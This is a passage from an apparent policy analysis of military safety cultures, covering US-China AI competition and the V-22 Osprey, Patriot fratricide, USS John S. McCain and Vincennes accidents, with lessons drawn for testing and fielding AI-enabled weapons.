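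The public evidence therefore does not show that the PLA accepts more or less risk than the US military, but it suggests that the PLA has had trouble measuring the risk. This could lead it to field less reliable AI even if its commanders were as cautious as American ones. Bresnick found that the two militaries face similar difficulties in making AI trustworthy, but thought weak standards and testing might be a particular problem for China.

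Scharre's concern about orders from the top remains plausible, especially when those orders come with a deadline. He said Xi had directed the PLA to be ready to take Taiwan by force by 2027, and doubted it would be ready in time. An officer responsible for a drone programme that was behind schedule would have reason to play down its failures as 2027 approached. This is a reason to look for such cases, but it does not show that any have occurred.

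### How belief in a careless rival encourages haste

Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, once asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. Even if China has not built such weapons, an American official who thinks the PLA might do so can argue for removing a human check or shortening a test. A Chinese official can make the same argument about the United States.

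Each side can also believe it is the one falling behind. Bresnick writes that American experts increasingly fear China has overtaken the United States, while Chinese specialists think the United States leads. Several of the Chinese articles cited publicly reported American tests as evidence of that lead. If the Pentagon announces a successful test to reassure its own commanders, it may also give Chinese officers another reason to hurry. This complicates Scharre's advice that governments should tell each other more about testing. Learning what the Pentagon refuses to field would reassure a rival more than watching a demonstration of what its drones can do.

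A false belief about a rival can raise the risk of disaster as much as a true one. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team race, under the same assumptions as before, if each team wrongly thought the other took no precautions, each would cut its safety level from 0.75 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster would double from 25 to 50 per cent.

A careless rival is not always worth copying, however. The United States gave up biological weapons because the danger to its own side was too great, even though, as Scharre noted, other countries probably still have small secret programmes. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that often fires on friendly troops. Work's question is much harder to answer when speed is very valuable, as it is for a ship under attack by several missiles at once, than when a person has minutes to check a target. An official who cites Chinese carelessness as a reason to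 hurry should therefore be able to explain what the extra speed would achieve in the intended use.

Accidents could strengthen each side's suspicions. If a Chinese drone boat hit an American ship in the South China Sea, officials in Washington might not know whether the software had failed or someone had ordered the collision. Scharre proposed an agreement on how autonomous craft should behave near each other, modelled on the US-Soviet agreement to prevent incidents at sea. Bresnick suggested talks on standards for testing military AI, although he thought a binding agreement unlikely after the tensions at the first US-China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Even a modest agreement could help officials recognise a malfunction, because they would know what the other side's craft was supposed to do.

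## The V-22 Osprey and the acceptance of training deaths

More American troops died in accidents than in combat from 2006 through 2021, a period that included two wars. The Congressional Research Service's *Trends in Active-Duty Military Deaths From 2006 Through 2021* (2022) counts 19,378 active-duty deaths in those years. Accidents caused 6,198 of them, or 32 per cent, while combat caused 3,631, including later deaths from wounds.

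Many of the accidents had nothing to do with training. Vehicles played a part in 39 per cent of accidental deaths and alcohol or drugs in 14 per cent, and the categories don't separate a failed parachute jump from a car crash on leave. The number of accidental deaths has also fallen, from more than 500 a year between 2006 and 2008 to 301 in 2021, so the services have not accepted a fixed number of deaths.

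The losses from training and routine work are clearer in aviation. After a run of fatal crashes in 2017 and 2018, Congress set up the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety to find the causes. Its *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) counts 6,079 accidents outside combat in the fiscal years 2013 to 2018. They killed 198 people, destroyed 157 aircraft and cost $9.41 billion. Another 26 people died in military aviation accidents during the commission's work.

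The overall rate of the most serious accidents fell slightly. Class A mishaps, then defined as those causing a death, a permanent disability or at least $2 million of damage, averaged 1.33 per 100,000 flight hours, down from 1.41 in the previous six years. But the Marine Corps' Class A rate rose from 2.43 to 3.30, and the department's rate of less serious Class C mishaps rose from 19.45 to 23.37. The commissioners took the increase in Class C mishaps as a warning, because a few inches can make the difference between a dented aircraft and a fatal crash.

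When the commission asked thousands of pilots and mechanics what would cause the next accident, their answers included too few flying hours, poor training, unreliable funding and a relentless pace of work. One junior Marine said his unit was reusing disposable $5 filters because it had run out of money but still had missions to fly. No senior official had to sign for the risk of reusing them. A Marine supervisor told the commission, "Guys are going to take risks they don't even know is a risk."

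### The crashes of 2000

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. The Marine Corps wanted it to replace transport helicopters from the 1960s. In April 2000, during operational testing, a crew descending quickly towards an airfield in Arizona lost control, and all 19 Marines on board died. The aircraft had entered vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. If this happens to only one of an Osprey's two rotors, the aircraft rolls over.

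Engineers knew about the hazard from helicopters, and the flight manual limited how fast a pilot could descend. They knew much less about how an Osprey would behave beyond that limit. The programme was already late, and congressional auditors reported in 2001 that, to save time and money, it had flown only about a third of the fast-descent tests it first planned. By skipping the rest, its managers accepted this uncertainty on behalf of the infantrymen who would ride in the aircraft.

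That November the Pentagon's independent test director, Philip Coyle, judged the Osprey operationally effective but not operationally suitable, meaning that it could carry out its missions but was too unreliable and needed too much maintenance. Officials were still deciding whether to approve full production when a second Osprey crashed in North Carolina on 11 December, killing four Marines. A hydraulic line had failed, and an error in the flight-control software then made the aircraft uncontrollable as the crew tried to recover. Because the crash came so soon after Coyle's report, nobody can tell whether his finding alone would have delayed production.

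American officers, too, can keep bad news from their leaders. In January 2001 the Marine Corps removed the commander of its Osprey training squadron after a recording emerged in which he told Marines to falsify maintenance records. Investigators did not link the false records to either crash, but the records made the aircraft look more ready than it was, at a time when its poor reliability was the main argument against buying more.

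The Pentagon eventually decided to continue the program. In 2001, a review panel recommended that engineers fix the aircraft before the services bought it in large numbers, and the fleet stayed on the ground for more than 17 months. Engineers redesigned the hydraulic lines and corrected the software, and test pilots explored vortex ring state at safe altitudes. Testers found the Osprey suitable in 2005, the Pentagon approved full production, and the Marine Corps fielded it in 2007. Because of the delay, Marines flew in old helicopters for several more years.

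The pause seems to have been worthwhile. Briefly's *New Reports Reveal Years of Unaddressed Osprey Safety Risks* quotes John Pike, a defence analyst, as saying that the loss rate "went down dramatically" once engineers had dealt with vortex ring state. This is the best evidence in the Osprey's history that formal testing and a long pause can correct a hurried programme, although 23 Marines had died before the pause began.

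### Faults in the clutch and the gears

Other hazards appeared after the Osprey entered service. In 2010 crews first experienced a hard clutch engagement, in which the clutch between an engine and its rotor slips and then grips again, sending a surge of power through the drive system. The joint office that manages the Osprey for three services, overseen by Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), classed the hazard as serious, redesigned the clutch and gave pilots new guidance. But NAVAIR later admitted, according to the aviation news service The Air Current, that an "incomplete understanding" of the fault kept it from reducing the risk effectively until 2023, when it limited how long the part could stay in service.

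The limit came too late for five Marines who died in California in June 2022. Rosenberg, writing for Janes, reported that investigators found no fault with the crew or the maintenance. An earlier limit would have required buying more parts and keeping some aircraft in the hangar. The office may not have known in 2010 that a limit would work, but it knew that its existing measures had not stopped the events.

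The second fault was in the gears' metal. Tiny impurities, called inclusions, can leave a weak spot from which a crack spreads. The problem dated back to 2006, according to the Associated Press' *Navy investigation finds Osprey safety issues were allowed to grow for years* (2025). Another AP report, *Weak spots in metal may have led to fatal Osprey crash*, describes seven earlier cases of cracking in related gears.

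On 29 November 2023, an Air Force Osprey was flying to an exercise in southern Japan when a detector alerted its crew to metal in the left gearbox's oil. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* reconstructs the next 49 minutes. After a third alert, the rules called for a landing as soon as practical but let the pilot carry on if he judged it reasonable. He was about 10 miles from a suitable airfield but continued towards Okinawa, across almost 300 nautical miles of open water.

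Two more alerts followed, and then a more urgent warning that required a landing as soon as possible. The pilot turned towards an airport about 60 miles away, although another runway was closer, and on arrival he let a civilian aircraft take off first. The gearbox broke apart at about 800 feet, and all eight people on board died.

Landing after the third alert would have caused little disruption, because a spare Osprey was flying with the group as a replacement. The crew never discussed switching to it. Brigadier General Michael Conley, who led the investigation, found that the pilot's decisions had helped cause the crash. He also blamed the programme office for giving too little attention to its own safety assessments of the gearbox and for not sharing them properly with the services.

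The pilot therefore accepted a risk whose size he didn't know. The Air Current found that the people who assessed the gearbox had assumed pilots would land promptly after an alert, although the rules gave pilots wide discretion to keep flying. They were relying on the pilot as a safeguard, but nobody had given him the information or instructions he needed to act as one.

Accounts differ on whether anyone had formally accepted the risk. Some of the assessments The Air Current obtained had rated it as serious years earlier. The Associated Press, drawing on NAVAIR's review, reported that the office did not formally assess or accept the manufacturing defect until March 2024, more than three months after the crash. On either account, the fleet had flown with the hazard for well over a decade.

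### Grounding and return

The services grounded every Osprey in December 2023. They resumed flying on 8 March 2024, according to Aerossurance's *Deadly Delay*. Engineers had not yet removed the flaw, so crews could fly only within 30 minutes of a suitable airfield. ABC News' *Japan Osprey crash caused by cracks in a gear* reports that they also had to land as soon as practical after the first alert and as soon as possible after the second.

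In November 2024, another Osprey had a gear fail for the same reason just before landing in New Mexico. The crew survived. NAVAIR then grounded part of the fleet and restricted aircraft with newer gears, because records of past failures showed that most flawed gears break early in their lives. A cleaner steel should cut such failures by 85 per cent, but an internal assessment from December 2024 concluded that the risk would still be in the "serious" category. The first complete sets of the new gears were due in January 2026, and the services do not expect to finish the clutch and gearbox repairs until 2033 or 2034.

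The alternative to flying under restrictions was to ground more than 400 aircraft for years. That would have left the Marine Corps without its main transport for troops, and might have pushed crews into older aircraft with their own hazards. Flying under restrictions may well have been the right choice in 2024. The long silence before the crash is much harder to defend, since the new landing rules needed no new parts and the services could have adopted them years earlier. The rules would have cut some missions short unnecessarily, because many alerts turn out to be harmless, but that loss was small compared with eight deaths and a three-month grounding. The failure to adopt them sooner is the strongest sign in this history that the programme accepted more risk than its own aims justified.

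### Hazards that stayed open

NAVAIR and the US Government Accountability Office published separate reviews on 12 December 2025. Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025) summarises NAVAIR's findings on the 12 Class A mishaps of the previous four years. Seven involved failures of parts that the programme had already identified as major problems. The reviewers also found that none of the inquiries from 2001, 2009 and 2017 had included a way to check whether anyone carried out its recommendations.

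Twelve of the Osprey's unresolved hazards could destroy an aircraft and were likely to occur at least once in a million flight hours. The F-35 fighter had two in that category. An official may reasonably accept one such hazard when examining it alone, but twelve that only just meet the threshold would together produce an event about every 83,000 flight hours. Most such events end safely, and only three of the 74 that crews had experienced were catastrophic. Still, NAVAIR admitted that it did not regularly review whether the accumulated risk was acceptable.

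GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) found the same backlog, with a median age of about nine years for 28 unresolved hazards. Moldafsky's testimony to Congress, *Osprey Aircraft* (2026), listed the reasons officials gave for the backlog, including difficult engineering, shifting budgets and three services with fleets of very different sizes. Squadrons had named overworked mechanics and inexperienced aircrew among their main safety concerns, but the programme office never analysed these risks because staffing and training were the services' responsibility. The Pentagon agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, but all were still open in July 2026.

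NAVAIR (2025) maintained that the Osprey was airworthy "under established controls", and some outsiders think the aircraft's bad reputation is unfair. Laird (2025), in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, ranks its long-run accident record near the middle among American military aircraft. Military Times' *V-22 Osprey at risk of more catastrophic mishaps, Navy review finds* (2025) acknowledges that the Marine version has had fewer mishaps than the fleet average.

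The comparison depends partly on which accidents are counted. GAO combined Class A and Class B accidents, which includes any accident with at least $600,000 of damage. By that measure, the Marine Osprey had one of the ten highest rates among 21 Navy and Marine aircraft in nine of ten years, and the Air Force version had the highest rate of 37 types in five of nine years. The Air Force has only 52 Ospreys, so a few accidents change its rate substantially. But even an average accident rate would not excuse leaving known faults unaddressed for nine years.

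### Habit or experience

The services may have grown used to these deaths as part of maintaining readiness. About 33 people a year died in military aviation outside combat during the period the commission studied. Pike called the Osprey's later losses "normal accidents". NAVAIR's own explanation for the slow repairs included a lack of "urgency", money and technical solutions.

Divided responsibility could have caused these delays, with each service waiting for another to pay and the programme office waiting for all three, so this evidence does not show that an officer weighed the deaths and found them tolerable. If nobody was responsible for the hazards, appointing a named official with a budget and a deadline might be enough. But if senior officers knew about the hazards and were content to wait, that official would approve the risks without fixing them.

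Experience with accidents has also given the armed forces some useful habits. They sort mishaps by severity and count them against hours flown, so they can see a rising rate even when the crashes look unrelated. After a death, they appoint a board that can examine wreckage and question witnesses. Conley's board publicly criticised both a dead pilot and the office responsible for his aircraft. The armed forces can also ground a fleet within days. Companies that develop AI for civilian use can withdraw a product and investigate a failure too, but they have no shared severity scale or common count of accidents per hour of use.

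The military system is still weaker than it looks. The aviation commission found that the services recorded accidents inconsistently and that the Pentagon was not organised to analyse the results. Commercial airlines do this better, and track near misses closely to prevent crashes. Richard Healing, the commission's vice chairman, told Defense Daily that the services "were not collecting all the data they could". In the Osprey's case, the services had enough data to identify both faults, but no rule forced anybody to act on an old warning before an aircraft crashed.

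These counts also leave out accidents in combat, and most of the deaths they record are of the military's own personnel. If an AI-enabled weapon misidentified a family as fighters during a battle, their deaths would not appear in any figure the commission used. A service's accident rate could fall every year while the risk of such errors grew.

### A fault in every copy

An Osprey can carry more than 20 people, and a crash rarely kills anyone outside the aircraft, so the loss is limited, however terrible. The faulty gears were in use across the fleet, but the impurities were scattered at random and the gears broke one at a time. Investigators could study each failure, notice that newer gears were more dangerous and restrict the aircraft that had them.

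Unlike random impurities, a software error is present in every copy, and every copy will fail if it meets the same trigger. A shared error need not endanger the whole fleet. The one involved in the North Carolina crash of 2000 was present in every aircraft, but it endangered only those with a broken hydraulic line. An AI-enabled system may have far more widespread triggers, such as a change in the weather or a new kind of camouflage. An enemy who discovers one can use it against every unit at once.

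Suppose a force has 400 drones, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. It will lose about four a year and almost never more than a dozen. Now suppose that the drones are mechanically perfect but share a software fault, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of disabling all 400 at once. The average loss is still four a year, but there is an 82 per cent chance that the force will go 20 years without losing a drone. During that time, a commander who judges safety by past losses will think the second fleet much safer than the first.

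Grounding an AI model would also be harder. The services could manage without Ospreys for three months in peacetime because they had other aircraft. If the same model guided the drones, sorted the intelligence and chose targets for the air defences, a commander would lose all three by switching it off, and so would be under heavy pressure to leave it on.

One advantage of copying is that a repair can spread as quickly as a fault. Engineers need until the 2030s to replace the Osprey's gears, but they could send corrected software to every drone in days. They would first have to find the error and show that the correction had not introduced another, which would also be in every copy.

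## Patriot and USS John S. McCain: accidents that began in software acquisition

The flaws in the Osprey's gears arose by chance, but in two other sets of fatal accidents, most of the equipment worked as its designers intended. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker although its steering was working. These accidents killed thirteen people in total. Neither the Patriot nor the destroyer's steering was a modern AI-enabled system, but in both cases a crew had to make a quick decision using only what the software showed them.

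### A British jet over Kuwait

A Patriot battery uses a radar and a control station to find targets and guide missiles towards them. In 2003 its task was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, but it had no orders to shoot at aircraft. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, wrote in a 2017 essay for the think tank CNAS that it was among the first American systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat. He meant that it could apply lethal force with little direct human oversight.

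Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the jet. The software compared the jet's flight path with its criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide instead of the few that Iraq might have. The Tornado met them, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed it as a missile coming straight at the battery.

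The crew had one more automatic check, identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends out a signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers. The battery sent an encrypted signal, known as Mode 4, and got no answer. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a failed power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted signal, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, which investigators thought might explain the missing codes. With only the relay, the crew also could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

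According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about a minute to decide. They followed their rules of engagement and fired, and both men in the Tornado died instantly. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds, while The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the first classification to the jet's destruction. The figures may cover different stages. The ministry's is the best supported, because its investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses from both countries.

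Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. Its pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. About a week after that, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. *Machine Failing* links the error to "ghost tracks", false missile trajectories that could appear when several Patriot radars positioned close together tracked the same aircraft. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with a Patriot unit during the war, describes in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) how crews saw incoming missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles.

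The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But the board's task force found three weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents. Mode 4 had performed very poorly. Air-defence systems did not share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot was also largely automatic, and its operators were trained to trust its software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

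Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. The task force estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, and the software mistook an aircraft for a missile only once in a million, it would still have raised two false alarms alongside nine real ones. A crew that fired at every alarm would have hit a friendly aircraft in two of eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, which is the rate Hawley reports for American Patriot units in the war. The error rate in this example is invented, but it shows why a crew judging an alarm needs to know how many friendly aircraft are nearby as well as how rarely the software makes mistakes.

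### Faults the Army already knew about

The Army should have expected these problems. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had permanently fixed it. In a briefing after the shootings, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that too few aircraft were positively identified during exercises and tests in the region. It recommended operating Patriot manually and avoiding having batteries work alone.

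According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had also shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but engineers did not fully correct this in later software, and instructors did not teach crews about it. Scharre, whom *Machine Failing* cites on this point, found that one of the errors seen in operational testing was mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, the same error that killed the Tornado's crew.

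After the war, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked researchers to explain how Patriot units had got into this position. He worried that operators lacked vigilance and had an "absolute trust in automation". The researchers, led by Hawley, agreed that automation bias had played a part but thought the operators did not deserve most of the blame. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had encouraged the whole air-defence branch to react quickly and trust the system. Crews practised routines until they could do them without thinking, but had little practice at deciding whether an alarm was false. The branch also tended to assign inexperienced people to make firing decisions. The Army's own investigators called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

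Earlier test reports had recorded some of these problems, but evaluators and managers often described them as training issues that units could fix later. Hawley found that units rarely did. The design depended on operators catching the software's classification errors, yet nobody had tested whether they could.

The Army had good reason to automate Patriot, because a crew facing many missiles at once could not examine each one. Narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles might also have let an unfamiliar one through. But drills with false alarms and safe return routes for aircraft would barely have weakened missile defence. The Army's failure to adopt these precautions after tests had revealed the danger is better evidence that it underweighted safety than its decision to automate is. There is no sign that fear of a rival caused this failure, and officials had more than a decade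 after the 1991 war to act on what testers told them.

### The collision of USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait. A touch-screen system let the destroyer's sailors steer and set engine power from several stations. One helmsman was doing both jobs, and the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, ordered a second sailor to take over the engines from a neighbouring station, the lee helm.

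A sailor moving control of the engines to another station also moved control of the steering by mistake. This was possible because the system was in backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against such transfers, according to *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents. The helmsman found that his controls no longer worked and thought the steering had failed, although it was working from the other station.

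A second mistake sharpened the turn. Sailors can link the two propellers' throttles to change together, but they had not done so. When the captain's team ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman reduced power only to the port (left) propeller. Professional Mariner, a shipping magazine, reports that one propeller was soon turning at 44 revolutions a minute and the other at 87. The uneven thrust swung the ship to the left, towards the tanker. Sailors at an emergency steering position in the stern then briefly turned the rudders the wrong way.

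Steering had moved to the wrong station at 5:20:39, and the ships collided at 5:24. The tanker's bow hit a compartment where twelve sailors were sleeping. According to the Naval Safety Command, the impact crushed the compartment from 15 feet wide to five, and fuel and water filled it in less than a minute. Two sailors got out and ten died. Another 48 people were injured elsewhere on the ship.

Pressing a single button would have returned control to the helmsman and, according to NTSB findings reprinted by the boating magazine PassageMaker, would probably have prevented the collision. But the ship's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations, and the crew's training did not ensure they could do it. The lee helmsman and others on the bridge were also acutely tired.

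These sailors had gone through a formal qualification programme, but those who ran it could not tell whether a sailor was ready. The Navy's investigators, quoted by KPBS (2017), found that several of the sailors lacked basic knowledge of the steering system, and that the people responsible for their training did not know enough to keep the programme rigorous. Even the senior officer in charge of training standards lacked a general understanding of how to transfer steering between stations. Some of the sailors had recently come from the damaged cruiser USS Antietam, which had very different controls, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

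Investigators gave different weight to the crew and the equipment. When the U.S. Navy released its first findings in November 2017, its most senior officer, Admiral John Richardson, cited "multiple failures by watch standers". The NTSB put more of the responsibility on the Navy. It found that the probable cause was a lack of effective oversight, which had led to poor training and procedures, and that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely. Its seven recommendations included asking the Navy to follow an established design standard when modernising such controls, to make sailors prove they could transfer steering, and to keep ships out of backup mode except in an emergency.

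Sanchez used that mode because he had been unable to understand some of the system's automatic functions during sea trials and had got used to running it without them. *Machine Failing* also reports that crews regularly switched off the touch screens to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and ignored fault messages because the displays were hard to read. Engineers considered the system unstable, according to a ProPublica investigation summarised by Longreads, and the Navy had installed it partly to reduce the number of sailors needed to steer a ship.

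After the collision, the Navy asked its crews what controls they wanted, and they overwhelmingly preferred physical throttles, which an operator can feel and see moving. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw shipbuilding programmes, called the result "really eye-opening" and said the Navy had made the controls "overly complex", Gizmodo reported. In August 2019 officials announced that they would put mechanical controls back on destroyers, starting the following summer.

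### Ding's argument about late feedback

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that both accidents began with the way the US military buys software. Other researchers have asked whether complex systems make accidents inevitable or whether a disciplined organisation can prevent them, but Ding starts his analysis with the contract. According to one study he cites, 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions in military aviation are made at the concept stage, before any crew has used the system.

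Much military software has followed the waterfall model, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor then designs and builds the software, and military users test it near the end. In an iterative method, developers build a small working version, let users try it, correct it and repeat this many times. The first trial may show that a requirement that seemed sensible when it was written is a mistake, while it is still easy to change.

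Ding identifies three ways in which late feedback leads to accidents. Engineers who have never worked in a combat control room may build displays that confuse people under stress. They may also fail to foresee how crews will use the system. When a final test reveals a hazard, the contractor has already built the rest of the system around the design that caused it, so managers may decide that fixing it would cost too much.

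A Patriot failure in 1991 shows the second problem. The system's clock lost accuracy the longer the computer ran, which made its tracking of incoming missiles less precise. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would leave the computer running long enough for the error to matter. A crew in Saudi Arabia did, and Patriot failed to stop a Scud missile, which hit an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. To prevent this, the engineers needed to know how crews worked; it did not require better discipline in the battery or a simpler system.

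The oldest of Ding's four main cases is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The display showed the airliner's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to work this out by comparing successive readings.

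Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, pushed for a rate-of-change indicator in the mid-1970s. He told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. The Navy commented on the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours, and the Pentagon's software standard limited how much designers and users could revise them together. Researchers still disagree about why the crew misread the airliner's altitude. One reconstruction suggests that Aegis had given the airliner's track number to a Navy aircraft coming in to land, without alerting the operators. That would also be a fault in the display's design, but Jaffe's indicator would not have fixed it.

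Patriot and the McCain are the second and third cases. Ding traces the problem with the Navy's steering system to 2008, when the Navy announced a contract with Northrop Grumman. The Navy did not consult its own specialists in how people use equipment, although replacing physical throttles with touch screens went against principles they already held.

The fourth case is a success. In August 2021 the US Air Force flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days, using scheduling software from Kessel Run, its own software unit. The software began to fail when there were more flights than it could handle. Kessel Run's engineers tested fixes on a separate copy while liaison officers told them what planners needed, and they had a set of fixes working within 12 hours. In 2006 the Air Force had given Lockheed Martin an earlier project to modernise this kind of software, but a decade later the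 project still had little contact with its users.

To test his theory, Ding worked out what evidence would support each explanation. If complexity was to blame, the accident should involve unexpected interactions between parts. If the organisation was to blame, better-trained operators should have been able to prevent it. If his own theory was right, the accident should trace back to a known or easily discovered fault that survived because of how the military bought the software. He checked these predictions against declassified documents, archived discussions among computer specialists and interviews with people who had built or tested the systems.

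These sources are valuable because official investigations often stop too soon. The military officers who usually staff them may be reluctant to implicate senior procurement officials. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. After the McCain collision, the Navy removed the ship's two top officers, and Sanchez pleaded guilty to negligence, while the officials and companies behind the steering system faced no such consequences. Officials who approve a confusing display have little personal reason to pay for a better one, since they will probably have moved to another job before anyone dies because of it.

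### How well the cases support him

The McCain is Ding's most convincing case. Early trials would have been quicker as well as safer. Sailors disliked the controls and were already working around them, so a few days of trials on one ship would probably have exposed the main problems. Instead, ten sailors died, the damage exceeded $100 million, and the Navy went without the destroyer for almost three years.

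Even here, the acquisition process explains only part of the accident. Two months earlier, another destroyer from the same fleet, USS Fitzgerald, had collided with a merchant ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (USNI News, 2017) describes a Fitzgerald bridge crew that ignored basic rules for tracking nearby ships, and leaders who did not follow procedures meant to prevent collisions. Its findings on that collision do not mention confusing steering controls. So a fleet with poorly prepared crews could have fatal collisions without a badly designed touch screen, and the Navy would have needed to improve training whatever it did about the software.

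The Tornado accident also had causes outside the Patriot developers' control, including a fault in a British aircraft, missing equipment and a poorly planned route home. A better development process might still have prevented it, for example by letting crews load criteria that matched Iraq's actual missiles.

A harder problem for Ding's theory is that Patriot's developers had more than one chance to listen. By 2003 the system had been in service for about two decades, and the Army had upgraded its software repeatedly, so test results that came too late for one version could still inform the next. Yet the misclassification problem persisted across versions. The order of the steps therefore cannot fully explain it, because a fix also depended on someone wanting to make it.

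After the war, the Army wrote a new version of Patriot's software, called Post-Deployment Build 6, partly to correct the faults that had contributed to the shootings. Hawley's team helped evaluate it in an operational test in the mid-2000s. Simulated friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that cause them, were "still all-too-frequent", and crews again lacked the training they needed. The evaluators reported these problems but could not force anyone to fix them. They faced "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release on the promise that somebody would fix the problems later, and the request for release mostly left out the human problems.

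Hawley also found that asking users for their opinions is not enough. Patriot evaluations had relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews, but soldiers new to a system "don't know what they don't know". Before 2003, many Patriot crews trusted the automation and would probably have said so on a form. Sailors on the McCain's sister ships could tell that the touch screens were bad, but a Patriot crew might go years without seeing a false alarm. Developers therefore also need to watch users handle rare and confusing situations and count their mistakes.

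These four cases support only limited conclusions about software in general. All four are American and three are accidents, and Ding did not count how many systems built by the sequential method have worked safely for decades, or how many iterative projects have failed. His cases can show how late feedback contributes to an accident, but not how much it raises the risk. The Kabul airlift adds little on that point, since it lasted only 17 days and involved a scheduling tool, whose failure might have sent an aircraft to the wrong airport but would not have fired a missile. It better supports the claim that close contact with users speeds up repairs. Ding accepts that constant releases without fixed requirements may be unsuitable for systems such as nuclear command and control.

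Some Pentagon project managers believe that the sequential method's strict requirements make software safer, and written requirements do give testers something to check. Frequent updates can also introduce new faults. If a military releases software every week but tests it properly only once a year, crews will use versions nobody has fully examined. Iteration is safer only if developers repeat the important safety tests before each release. Ding is also sceptical of the Pentagon's enthusiasm for iterative methods, which officials usually promote for their efficiency. A team told to deliver faster may collect plenty of feedback about the features users want but very little about potentially fatal faults.

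The accidents therefore give mixed evidence on whether bureaucracy can offset the pressure to hurry. Officials followed formal procedures when they approved designs that users had barely seen, and those procedures then made the designs expensive to change. But Patriot's operational tests, which were also part of the bureaucracy, found the fault that later killed two airmen. The tests didn't prevent the deaths because there was a gap in how the Army followed up on the results. Under Army rules, Hawley explains, a programme manager whose equipment shows a fault in testing must produce a plan to fix it, and an independent evaluator checks the progress. If the test shows that crews can't use the equipment safely, the evaluator may inform the commands responsible for training, but those commands don't have to reply.

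## SUBSAFE and Nimrod: one assurance system that worked and one that failed

The Army commands that received warnings about Patriot crews were free to ignore them. Under the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, a missing test record for one pipe joint can keep a submarine from going to sea. The Navy set up the programme in 1963 after a submarine sank with everyone on board. Britain's Ministry of Defence also had a formal process for showing that its Nimrod patrol aircraft were safe. Officials finished that work in March 2005, but eighteen months later a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died.

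Both were systems of assurance. Assurance is the evidence, and the review of that evidence, that justifies confidence in a system before and during use. Both also produced a lot of paperwork, so formality alone can't explain why only one worked.

### The loss of Thresher

On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher, then the most advanced American submarine, sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people on board. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that investigators concluded a joint in a seawater pipe had failed and flooded the engine room. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system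 froze and blocked the flow.

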